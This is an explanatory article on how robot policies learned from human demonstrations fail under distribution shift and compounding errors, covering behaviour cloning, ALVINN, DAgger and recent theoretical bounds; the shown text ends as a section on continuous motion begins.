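# Reliability of robot policies learned from human demonstrations

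## How robots learn from demonstrations, and what distribution shift means

Imitation learning, also called learning from demonstration, is a family of methods for teaching a robot a skill from recordings of a person performing it. The person usually controls the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and the person's commands. A learning algorithm then uses these recordings to fit a function, called the policy, that maps what the robot observes to its next action or actions. Once trained, the policy runs the robot without the person. Imitation learning dates from the 1980s. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, name it as the main basis of today's large-scale robot control.

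An expert can sometimes show a robot a task more easily or more safely than anyone can program it, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026). But recorded demonstrations cover only the situations that came up while a person was in control, and a household robot will meet others. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a laundry-folding robot that has to work in new homes, on clothes absent from its training. Gao and colleagues judged that policies could not yet generalise in this way reliably.

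### From recording to rollout

To teach a robot arm to pick up a mug from the kitchen counter and put it in a cupboard, for example, an operator steers the arm through the task with a joystick or a similar device. At every time step, the operator observes the situation, chooses an action and makes the robot carry it out, and the computer saves the observation and action as a pair (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The observation might consist of two camera images and the joint angles. In the simulated arm tasks that Park and Levine built, the action is a list of seven numbers for small changes in joint position, and the arm receives a new list fifty times a second.

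Each complete recording of this kind is called a demonstration. At fifty steps a second, a twenty-second mug demonstration yields a thousand pairs, so fifty demonstrations yield fifty thousand. Many research datasets contain 50 to 300 demonstrations per task, while recent large-scale systems train on orders of magnitude more robot data.

The most direct way to turn the pairs into a policy is behaviour cloning, which handles them as an ordinary problem of supervised learning: given this observation, predict that action. Written out, training looks for

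$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j,\ f(o_j,\theta)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of pairs pooled from all the demonstrations, $o_j$ is the $j$-th recorded observation, and $a_j$ is the operator's action at that moment. The policy's adjustable parameters $\theta$ are in practice the weights of a neural network, and $f(o_j,\theta)$ is the network's output for observation $o_j$. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the output is from the operator's action, and "arg min" selects the parameters that minimize the average loss. For a policy that outputs one definite action, a common loss is the squared distance $\lVert a_j - f(o_j,\theta)\rVert^2$. For a policy that outputs probabilities $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, the usual loss is $-\ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid o_j)$, which falls as the policy assigns more probability to the operator's action. Training computes the loss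 on a small random batch of pairs, adjusts $\theta$ slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats with another batch.

The sum includes only recorded observations, so what the policy would do on other observations doesn't affect the loss. The probabilistic version also treats the pairs as independent. Santana notes that this simplifies the computation but ignores the links between consecutive actions. In a kitchen those links are strong, because where the arm moves now determines what the camera records next.

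After training, the robot performs a rollout, which is one run of the policy without the operator, where the robot's own actions affect what it observes next. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), illustrates this cycle with a robot placing a mug. Sensors measure the arm and its surroundings, the policy selects an action, a controller converts the action into motor commands, the arm moves, and the sensors measure again. New observations can change the next action, but they do not change the policy's parameters. If the gripper misses the mug, the policy may respond to the new camera images, but it does not improve from the miss unless someone stores the episode and trains on it later. Success depends on where the mug ends up, not on how closely the robot's motions resemble the operator's.

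### Types of policy

The formula does not specify what kind of function $f$ is. The simplest choice is regression, in which a network outputs a single action and training minimises its squared distance from the demonstrated action. Regression can fail when good demonstrations differ. Suppose a sugar bowl stands between the arm and the cupboard, and the operator passed it on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half. The output with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the two actions, which sends the arm into the bowl.

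Diffusion and flow models get round this by representing a whole distribution over actions and drawing samples from it. Both start from random noise and transform it step by step into something the arm can execute. *ACG* (2025), a paper on flow-based robot policies, sets out the recipe for flow matching. Training takes a recorded action sequence $A$ and a sample of noise $\epsilon$ and mixes them,

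$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\tau$ lies between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the clean recording). The network receives the mixture, the observation and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction that leads from noise to action, which for this mixture is $A - \epsilon$. On the robot, the computation begins with fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until $\tau$ reaches 1. One draw of noise may end in the path to the left of the bowl and another in the path to the right. Park and Levine describe diffusion and flow matching as the most popular forms of behaviour cloning to date. Other designs choose among discrete action tokens, or score candidate actions with an energy function.

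Many current policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the policy predicts at once and the robot carries out without a new observation. The policy is $\pi(a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+k-1} \mid o_t)$, where $t$ is the current time step and $k$ is the length of the chunk. A chunk of 25 actions at 50 per second lasts half a second, during which the policy cannot react if the mug moves. Chunking still often improves performance a great deal because of how errors develop in continuous motion.

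A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the cupboard", and outputs robot actions. Developers usually build it on a network already trained on large collections of images and text, so that it starts with some information about what mugs and cupboards look like. But Gao, Gautam and colleagues remark that recognising a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it. These labels overlap, since a VLA can produce action chunks through a flow model, and behaviour cloning with flow matching and action chunks is now a standard way to train large robot systems.

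Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a reward function instead of demonstrations. The designer writes this function to score states or actions, for example by giving one point when the mug stands upright in the cupboard. The robot tries different actions, and training shifts the policy towards those that earn more reward. The robot usually practises in the situations its own mistakes produce, which doesn't happen in plain behaviour cloning. Gammelli and colleagues describe several drawbacks. A good reward function is hard to write, a policy can score well on a poor one by behaving in ways nobody wanted, and trial and error on a real robot can be expensive or unsafe. They say reinforcement learning may be the better choice where a good simulator lets the robot practise cheaply, and they warn that imitating an inconsistent or mediocre expert may not give the desired performance. Inverse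 reinforcement learning combines the two approaches by inferring a reward function from demonstrations.

### What distribution shift means

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Statisticians have a finer vocabulary, although they do not use it uniformly. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of the term "covariate shift" and found some that contradict each other. The definitions they proposed instead concern a classifier with an input and a correct output. They carry over to a robot if the input is the observation $o$ and the correct output is the right action $a$, meaning the action a competent demonstrator would take. The joint distribution of the two then splits into factors:

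$$P(o, a) = P(o)\,P(a \mid o)$$

The factor $P(o)$ describes how often each observation occurs, and $P(a \mid o)$ describes which action is right given the observation. In covariate shift, only $P(o)$ differs between training and use, whereas in concept shift only $P(a \mid o)$ differs. Both factors can also change together, a case that Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside as rarer and, in their view at the time, impossible to solve.

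The remedy depends on which factor has changed. Under covariate shift, the old demonstrations are still correct but incomplete, so more varied recordings can fill the gap. If $P(a \mid o)$ has changed, some of the old demonstrations are wrong for the new setting, and collecting more like them makes the problem worse. The definition also covers observations that appear in no recording, for which the right action is the one the operator would have taken.

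Shifts on a robot also differ in their source. A policy-induced shift is a covariate shift caused by the policy's own errors. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute it to feedback, in which each action affects the next input through the physical world and sometimes directly, when the policy receives its own previous action as part of its input. Let $\rho_E$ be the distribution of situations when the demonstrator is in control, and $\rho_\pi$ the distribution when the policy is. Behaviour cloning minimises the average error over $\rho_E$, but the robot's performance depends on the average error over $\rho_\pi$. Ordinary supervised learning has no such gap, so a low error on held-out examples predicts a low error in use. On a robot, $\rho_\pi$ moves away from $\rho_E$ as soon as the policy deviates from the demonstrator, and small errors may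 then grow.

Santana attributes the deviations to too small a network, too few demonstrations, chance in the environment, noisy sensors and delayed motor commands. Demonstrators add deviations of their own because people overshoot, hesitate and move jerkily.

An environment shift is a change outside the policy, such as a new room, object, camera position or surface. It would occur even if the policy had copied the demonstrator perfectly in the training kitchen. Some of these shifts change the dynamics, the rule that determines which state follows from a given state and action. Others change the goal. Neither kind is necessarily a covariate shift, as some cases from the mug task show.

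### Four cases

| Case | What has changed | Right action for the same observation | Covariate shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper drifts 2 cm off course | The arm's position, through the policy's own errors | Unchanged | Yes, policy-induced |
| The kitchen is new | The surroundings | Usually unchanged | Usually, as an environment shift |
| The counter is slippery | The dynamics | Changed, if the task needs different handling and the observation does not reveal the slipperiness | No, under those conditions |
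| Another owner wants mugs kept elsewhere | The goal | Changed, unless the input names the place | No, without such an input |

Suppose a robot arm reaching for a mug drifts 2 cm to the left of every recorded path. The mug, the counter and the goal haven't changed, and an operator who took over would steer right. That correction would also have been right when the demonstrations were recorded, but they don't include it because no operator needed to make it. If a passer-by had bumped the arm, the observation would be just as unfamiliar, but the shift would come from the environment rather than from the robot's own movements.

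Human demonstrations are likely to leave such gaps. Park and Levine hypothesise that they follow very narrow paths, without the random jitter that programmers often add to computer-generated ones. They also suppose that people's actions depend on earlier events as well as the present state, and that people solve the same task in visibly different ways. When they trained policies on simulated demonstrators with these properties, the policies showed several puzzling behaviours that roboticists had reported with human data, which fits the hypothesis.

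Gao, Belkhale and colleagues classify changes to a task by what they alter. A visual change alters the initial images, a semantic change alters the instruction, and a behavioural change alters the actions an expert would take. If a new kitchen has a worktop of a different colour, the change is purely visual. If the worktop is higher, the change is both visual and behavioural, because the arm must reach higher. The higher worktop can still be a covariate shift if the cameras capture its height, because a single rule ("move the gripper to where the mug stands") then covers both kitchens. "Behavioural" therefore covers more than changes in $P(a \mid o)$. A change is behavioural if an expert would act differently in the two versions of the task, but it is still a covariate shift if the expert would act the same way given the same observation.

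A new kitchen fails that test when the same image requires a different action. For example, a cupboard door might look like the old one but open with a push instead of a pull.

On a slippery counter, the same sideways nudge sends the mug farther than before. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues classify surface friction as an unobserved scene change that affects behaviour. If the counter looks the same wet or dry, but a careful operator would push more gently when it is wet, then the same observation calls for different actions and the shift is not covariate. It is not purely a concept shift either, because the mug also slides into positions that seldom occur in the recordings, which changes $P(o)$.

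Whether the wet counter is a case of covariate shift depends on what the policy receives as input. Corfield's *Projection and Projectability*, which discusses how far any observed regularity extends to new cases, notes that some shifts arise because the people who collected the data left out a relevant feature, and that including it would have turned the problem into covariate shift. For the wet counter, a touch sensor would supply that feature, and the last second of video might too if the mug has already begun to slide. Slipperiness would then be part of the input, each input would again have a fixed right action, and the remaining problem would be a lack of recordings on wet counters. Friction hardly matters in a version of the task where the operator always grips the mug before it can move and lifts it straight up.

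**The other owner.** The kitchen, the mug and the images are identical, but the second owner keeps mugs on an open shelf by the sink. At the start of the task, $P(o)$ is unchanged but $P(a \mid o)$ is different, so this case is the closest to pure concept shift. The first owner's demonstrations now show the wrong action. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images would not raise an alert as the robot set off towards the cupboard instead of the shelf.

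If the policy accepts language, an instruction can convey the changed destination. When the owner asks for the mug to go on the shelf by the sink, the input differs from the recorded one, and the change becomes a covariate shift in the instruction. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues give the example of changing "put carrot on plate" to "put carrot in sink". The policy may still handle the new wording incorrectly. In their tests, openly available vision-language-action models often struggled when the meaning of the instruction changed, despite pretraining on internet-scale language data.

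### ALVINN

Roboticists encountered policy-induced shift long before most of this vocabulary was in use. ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, was a program that steered the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau presented the first version in *ALVINN* in 1988. It learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, not yet from a driver. Each picture was paired with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. At a fork, it could output two very different directions, one for each branch, and the steering often oscillated between them, a problem related to the sugar-bowl problem.

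Pomerleau already planned to train the network on real images while a person drove. He foresaw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the road centre after a mistake. Training on simulated images had a different problem, environment shift. A network trained on gentler curves than those of the test road performed poorly on sharp ones.

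*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) described the version that learned from a human driver. The network received the current camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, and was trained to output the direction in which the person was steering at that moment. This is now called behaviour cloning. The network had only five hidden units between the image and 30 possible steering directions. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings never showed how to return to it. Training on many similar images from long straight stretches also made the network lose what it had learned about curves and tend to steer straight ahead.

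To supply the missing situations, software shifted every camera image sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, seven to the left and seven to the right, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of position. The program moved nearby parts of the scene more than distant ones to keep the perspective right. It then adjusted the driver's steering direction for each of the 14 artificial images to allow for the displacement. To offset the monotony of straight roads, the program also kept a store of 200 scenes and replaced 15 of them in each cycle, the ten on which the network already did best and five others chosen at random.

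About fifty training cycles were enough, and they took about five minutes while a person drove at about 4 miles per hour. The network could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road that were not in the training run. Pomerleau did not report a drive by a network trained without the shifted images, so the support for using them comes from the reasoning behind them and the success of the whole system.

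The method widened $P(o)$ in the training data to include situations that the policy's own errors would create, and it supplied the right action for each. This was possible because the van's most important error was close to a single number, its sideways distance from the road centre, from which geometry gives both the altered image and the corrected steering. A gripper beside a mug can be wrong in position, height and angle at once. It may also tip the mug or block the camera's view of it, and then no simple shift of the picture gives the new image or the right correction.

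## Compounding errors: the classical analysis and its revision

Pomerleau gave ALVINN artificial examples of recovery, but he did not calculate how much steering errors could reduce performance without them. Compounding error is the growth of small action errors over a rollout because each one affects later observations. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) found that the loss in performance from small copying errors can grow with the square of the task's length. This result became a main argument for having an expert correct the policy during training. A 2024 analysis showed that the quadratic penalty disappears under certain assumptions, so the result's relevance to real robots now depends partly on whether they satisfy those assumptions.

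### The quadratic bound

Let $T$ be the horizon, which is the number of decision steps in the task. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ controls the robot for all $T$ steps. The demonstrator, whom this literature calls the expert, follows the policy $\pi^*$. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert at step $t$, in a state that the expert has reached, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over all the steps. Developers can estimate $e$ from held-out demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell's theorem is

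$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e.$$

Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, a university lecture, sets out a proof that considers two cases at every step $t$.

In the first case, the policy has matched the expert at every earlier step, so the robot is in a state the expert would also have reached. The policy then does worse than the expert at step $t$ only if it errs there, which adds at most $e_t$ to the expected cost.

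In the second case, the policy has already erred at least once. The robot may now be in a state that no demonstration contains, so the proof assumes the worst possible cost, 1. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the probability of this case is at most $e_1 + \dots + e_{t-1}$.

Together, the two cases add at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$ at step $t$. Summing over the whole task gives

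$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} (T-i+1)\,e_i \;\le\; T\sum_{i=1}^{T} e_i \;=\; T^2 e.$$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because the policy can make its first error at any of $T$ steps, and an error at step $i$ can spoil all $T-i+1$ steps from there to the end. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum in the middle expression is $T(T+1)e/2$, about half the bound.

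Suppose that a policy errs once in a thousand steps on the expert's states, that the task takes 500 steps (ten seconds at fifty steps a second), and that the policy never recovers after a first error. The chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. The expected number of bad steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{500}\left(1 - 0.999^{t}\right) \approx 107.$$

If errors did not propagate, a 500-step rollout would average $500 \times 0.001 = 0.5$ bad steps. With propagation, the average is 107, but 61% of rollouts have no bad steps and the rest have about 271 each. For a task of 1,000 steps, the overall average rises to about 368. Doubling the horizon multiplies the average by 3.4 here instead of 4, because a rollout can't contain more bad steps than it has steps.

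### Why the bound is tight

A three-state example in Sokolov's lecture reaches the bound exactly. The expert starts in state A, moves to state B at the first step and stays there, so the demonstrations never show state C. The learned policy copies the expert perfectly in B. But in A it takes the wrong action with probability $eT$ and ends up in C, where it keeps choosing wrongly and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. The expert spends only one of its $T$ steps in A, so the policy's error rate on the expert's states is $eT \times 1/T = e$. The expected total cost is $eT \times T = T^2 e$.

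With the earlier numbers, this policy gets the first step wrong half the time, but its average error on held-out demonstrations is still one in a thousand. Its expected cost is 250, compared with 107 when the errors are spread evenly. The average error rate therefore doesn't determine how well a policy will perform, because performance also depends on at which steps the errors occur and on their consequences.

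Sokolov also describes an example by Kääriäinen in which a program labels a sequence of items, using each label to predict the next. The correct labels are all the same, and the program repeats its previous label except for an occasional flip. After one flip, the labels stay wrong until a second flip corrects them. With a flip rate of 0.001, the program mislabels about 92 of 500 items on average.

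In most physical tasks, a policy can recover from errors more easily than in these examples. If each error in the 500-step task caused ten bad steps before the policy recovered, the expected number of bad steps would be about 5. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) therefore recommends treating $T$ as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions in the task.

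### DAgger

One remedy is to train on the states that the policy itself reaches. In their first version of this method, Ross and Bagnell trained a separate policy for each time step. To train the policy for step $t$, they ran the policies for the earlier steps and had the expert supply the right action in the states reached. Each policy was therefore trained on the same distribution of states that it encountered in use. But a 500-step task would need 500 policies, trained one after another.

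Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, replaced this with an algorithm that trains a single policy. They named it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and behaviour cloning on these recordings produces a first policy.
2. The current policy performs the task, and the computer records the states it reaches.
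3. For each of those states, the expert supplies the action they would have taken. The computer stores this action as a label, but the robot does not execute it.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and training on the whole collection produces the next policy. The process then returns to step 2.

After a chosen number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation. In one variant, the expert controls a share of the steps during data collection, because the first policies may waste time in states that later ones never visit. This share shrinks from round to round.

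Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting recognition. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person demonstrated steering on a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. The policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image and updated the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Plain behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. Bagnell reports that it averaged three to four failures per lap. He also says that a linear function was adequate for the task and that errors on held-out data were close to those on training data, which is evidence against the failures being caused by too simple a model or by overfitting. With an earlier interactive method, which chose at random among several policies, the kart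 still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, while the learned policy received only image features. A stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Under plain behaviour cloning, Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never showed how to get away from a wall. Adding more demonstrations did not help. DAgger's policies also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert labelled those positions and later policies learned to jump free. The average distance reached 2,980 when the policy alone collected the data after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control started at 100% and halved each round.

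In the handwriting task, the program recognized words one letter at a time, using its previous guess to help predict the next letter. It got 82% of letters right without using the previous guess, 83.6% when trained on the correct previous letters, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. The gain was smaller than in the games, probably because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input.

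Bagnell also reports an application to a flying robot that steered between trees in a dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. Its remaining crashes had a different cause, the policy's lack of memory. The robot would dodge a tree, lose sight of it and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. The right action depended on information missing from the policy's input, and corrective labels could not supply that information.

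### Recoverability

A linear guarantee requires both training on the policy's own states and a recoverable task. Let $u$ be the largest increase in expected remaining cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterward for the rest of the rollout. Here, a task is recoverable if $u$ is small and does not grow with the horizon.

If the gripper nudges a mug slightly off its spot, a competent operator needs a few extra steps to reach it, so $u$ is perhaps 10. If the gripper knocks the mug off the counter and breaks it, nobody can complete the task, so $u$ is close to the number of steps left.

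Ross and colleagues prove the guarantee by handing control from the expert to the policy one step at a time. Let $\pi_{1:t}$ be a controller that uses the learned policy for the first $t$ steps and the expert afterwards. With $t=0$ the expert does everything, and with $t=T$ the policy does. The controllers $\pi_{1:t-1}$ and $\pi_{1:t}$ differ in only one decision, at step $t$, in a state that the learned policy has reached. If the policy agrees with the expert there, the two controllers have the same expected cost from that state, and otherwise the cost rises by at most $u$. Adding up all $T$ handovers gives

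$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,e_\pi,$$

where $e_\pi$ is the policy's average error rate on the states it reaches itself. With $e_\pi = 0.001$ and $T = 500$, the extra cost is at most 5 if $u = 10$, but the limit rises to 250 if $u = 500$. When one mistake can ruin the task, the guarantee is again quadratic, even with DAgger.

DAgger is meant to make $e_\pi$ small, but the proof that it does so depends on two conditions. The training method must have the no-regret property, which means that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Some policy in the available class must also achieve a low error on all the states collected. There is generally no proof that neural networks have the no-regret property, although Bagnell reports that the approach is remarkably effective without one. Gao and colleagues caution in their *Physical AI* survey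 that the improved bounds do not guarantee performance with finite data. Ross and colleagues derived a finite-sample version, but it requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds and is stated relative to the best achievable training loss. The kart needed 15 rounds, so the proof is a poor guide to how much data DAgger uses in practice.

### Log-loss training without the quadratic penalty

The classical analysis bounds how much performance a policy loses at a given error rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead analyzed how well a policy performs after training on a given number of demonstrations. The difference matters because a longer demonstration also contains more recorded decisions to learn from.

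The revised analysis covers behaviour cloning with the log loss, $-\ln \pi(a \mid o)$, summed over every step. This sum is the negative logarithm of the product of the step probabilities, so minimising it selects the policy that makes the complete recorded action sequences most probable. The analysis can then deal with whole rollouts instead of separate steps.

Let $q$ be the probability that the policy and a deterministic expert disagree at least once in a rollout. In the 500-step example, $q$ is 0.39. The two visit the same states until they first disagree, so $q$ has the same value whichever of them is in control. Demonstrations therefore provide information about $q$ directly, and the shift from the expert's states to the policy's no longer adds a factor of $T$. If the total reward for a rollout lies between 0 and $R$, the policy loses at most $Rq$ on average compared with the expert.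 The classical proof bounds $q$ by adding up the error rates of all the steps. Foster and colleagues bounded it through the number of demonstrations $n$ and obtained

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ now stands for expected total reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the loss is at most 14% of $R$, whether the task has 50 steps or 500. A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, and a measure of their effective variety then replaces $\ln|\Pi|$.

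If the robot earns one point for a mug in the cupboard, $R$ is 1 and the horizon drops out. If every step earns up to one point, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows linearly, which earlier theory had promised only with an interactive expert. The result depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The policy class contains the expert's policy (realisability) | Error can grow with the horizon again, and more demonstrations need not remove it |
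| Training minimises the log loss, at least approximately | With a loss that only counts wrong actions, a small failure of optimisation can cost an extra factor of $T$ |
| The steps share parameters, as when one network runs the whole task | With separate parameters for each step, $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert$ grows with $T$, and the penalty is quadratic if every step earns reward |
| The expert always takes the same action in the same state | The loss shrinks only with $\sqrt{n}$, and learning can take on the order of $T^2$ demonstrations if every step earns reward |

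The demonstrations must also be independent runs of the same expert. The quantity $q$ counts any difference in action as a disagreement, which suits button presses better than joint movements, because continuous motions rarely match exactly. Errors in continuous motion can even grow exponentially.

The three-state example remains valid, but it assumes a policy with a given error rate and does not explain how training would produce it. Every demonstration shows the right action in state A. A policy that chooses the wrong action there half the time assigns the recordings a far lower probability than the expert's policy does, so training with log loss would not select it if the expert's policy were available.

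Foster and colleagues also constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which recovery is easy ($u = 1$). Every imitation method, with or without access to the expert during training, loses on the order of $T/n$ on this problem when each step can earn reward. Under the assumptions in the table, interaction with the expert therefore cannot improve the dependence on the horizon in every problem, but it can still help in particular ones. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger learns the correction from a few episodes, while a method limited to recordings has to learn the difficult first action.

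The main experiments used Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and the Atari game BeamRider. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning that always took their average or most probable action. The imitators started from random weights but had the same architecture as the experts, which ensured realisability. The horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps, and rescaling kept the expert's total reward constant. In Walker2d, the gap between expert and imitator was largely independent of the horizon. In BeamRider, it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer recordings contain more data. In a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences require a more complex policy, the gap increased with length.

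These experiments support the theorem in settings designed to satisfy its assumptions. They do not test human demonstrators, whose actions may vary and may depend on things the robot cannot observe. In Walker2d, policies trained with squared error performed similarly on average to those trained with log loss, but some policies with nearly the same validation loss earned quite different rewards.

### When recordings are enough

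Three years earlier, Spencer and colleagues had divided imitation problems into three regimes by whether the policy class contains the expert and which states the demonstrations cover.

In the easy, or realisable, regime, behaviour cloning recovers the expert's behaviour given enough data and a sufficiently flexible policy, and nobody needs to supply corrections. Spencer and colleagues found that the field's standard benchmarks fall in this regime. After training on 25 expert rollouts, behaviour cloning nearly matched or exceeded the expert on two simulated running tasks, scoring 5,349 against 5,496 on Walker2d and 4,605 against 4,487 on HalfCheetah. It also scored the maximum of 500 on a pole-balancing task. They concluded that these benchmarks are too easy to reveal the compounding errors that roboticists encounter. This limits what the later Walker2d result can show about harder tasks.

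In the hard regime, no available policy matches the expert, so some error is unavoidable. The learned policy reaches states that the expert never visits, and the recordings do not show how to recover. Spencer and colleagues argue that only repeated access to the expert can keep the error from growing quadratically in the worst case.

Between the two lies what they call the Goldilocks regime. The policy still cannot match the expert everywhere, but the expert visits every state that the policy will reach, at least occasionally. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often the expert does. If a gripper spends 10% of its time 2 cm off course under the policy and 1% under the operator, the ratio for those states is 10. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most

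$$\min\left(T\,C\,u\,e,\; T^2 e\right).$$

With $T = 500$, $e = 0.001$, $u = 10$ and $C = 5$, the bound is 25 instead of 250. Once $C$ reaches 50, the coverage no longer improves the bound. A few demonstrations that include wobbles and recoveries can therefore be more useful than many flawless ones.

For this regime, Spencer and colleagues proposed using a simulator instead of further expert labels. The current policy runs in the simulator to find which states it visits, and training then gives more weight to demonstrations from those states. If the estimated weights are accurate, the factor $C$ disappears from the bound. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that knowing exactly how actions change the state also helps in problems with a small, finite set of states, where it reduces the dependence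 on the horizon from $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$. A household robot rarely has an exact model of how crockery, cloth or food will respond to its actions.

Spencer and colleagues speculated that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice, but they could not test this with the standard benchmarks they used. For robots that learn from people, it is difficult to justify assuming the easy regime, because even an unlimited network cannot reproduce decisions that depend on information it does not receive. A person may remember which cupboard is full, or feel through the controls that a mug is slipping, while the policy receives only the latest camera images.

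### Does interaction with the expert help?

Later work has examined both what happens without realisability and how to count the expert's effort.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies misspecification, the case in which the policy class does not contain the expert. It compares the trained policy with the best policy in the class by how much their rollouts, taken as a whole, differ from the expert's. Even in well-behaved classes, the error after log-loss training can exceed the best achievable error by a factor proportional to the horizon. The recordings contain enough information to avoid this, but the known method for doing so is computationally impractical.

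Rohatgi and colleagues proved that this factor affects every training objective that sums a loss over the steps, including those of interactive algorithms, so interaction does not automatically remove it. Their result is compatible with DAgger's guarantee because the guarantee starts from the step-by-step error on visited states, whereas their result starts from the smallest achievable error over whole rollouts.

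A robot can also interact with its surroundings without asking the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy that cannot avoid some mistakes needs this practice to learn which ones cause failure. For example, a gripper that cannot copy an operator's wrist movement exactly may still pick up a mug from a different angle but could drop it if its grip is slightly weaker, and the demonstrations alone do not show this difference.

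Li and Zhang's *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) returned to the realisable case but measured cost by the individual label. Foster and colleagues had counted complete rollouts, which required an interactive expert to label every step. Li and Zhang's algorithm runs the policy, picks one state at random from the rollout, asks the expert for the right action there and updates the policy at once. After $N$ labels, the lost reward is at most on the order of $uT\ln|\Pi|/N$. For behaviour cloning on the same budget, the bound is $RT\ln|\Pi|/(cN)$, where $c$ is the cost of an interactive label relative to one recorded step. Interaction has the better guarantee when $c$ is well below $R/u$. If each of 500 steps earns up to one point ($R = 500$) and a mistake loses at most 10 ($u = 10$), interaction could keep that advantage even if a label cost several times as much as a recorded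 step.

On several of four simulated movement tasks, each 1,000 steps long, their algorithm matched or outperformed behaviour cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The experts were again trained networks, which can label any isolated state instantly and consistently.

The benefit of DAgger also depends on how much information the expert has. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review with experiments on planning problems outside robotics, compared three computer-generated experts. DAgger brought substantial gains mainly with the expert that had full information, and only marginal gains with the other two.

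People are a less convenient source of labels than programs. A person steering a robot that doesn't follow their corrections can't see what effect those corrections would have. Switching control back and forth between person and policy can make the system oscillate, which makes good corrections harder to give, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026). The HG-DAgger variant lets the person take over when the robot gets into trouble and return control afterwards. Many human interventions on current robots follow this pattern. Li and Zhang note that a short stretch of such corrections may cost less than labelling each of its states separately, but their cost model doesn't include this saving.

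## Compounding errors in continuous motion

The quadratic bound and the log-loss result both count any difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's as an error. Continuous motor commands almost never match exactly. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 4.00 mm and the policy moves it 4.01 mm, that counts as an error. The error rate is therefore close to 1 at every step, and neither result gives a useful guarantee.

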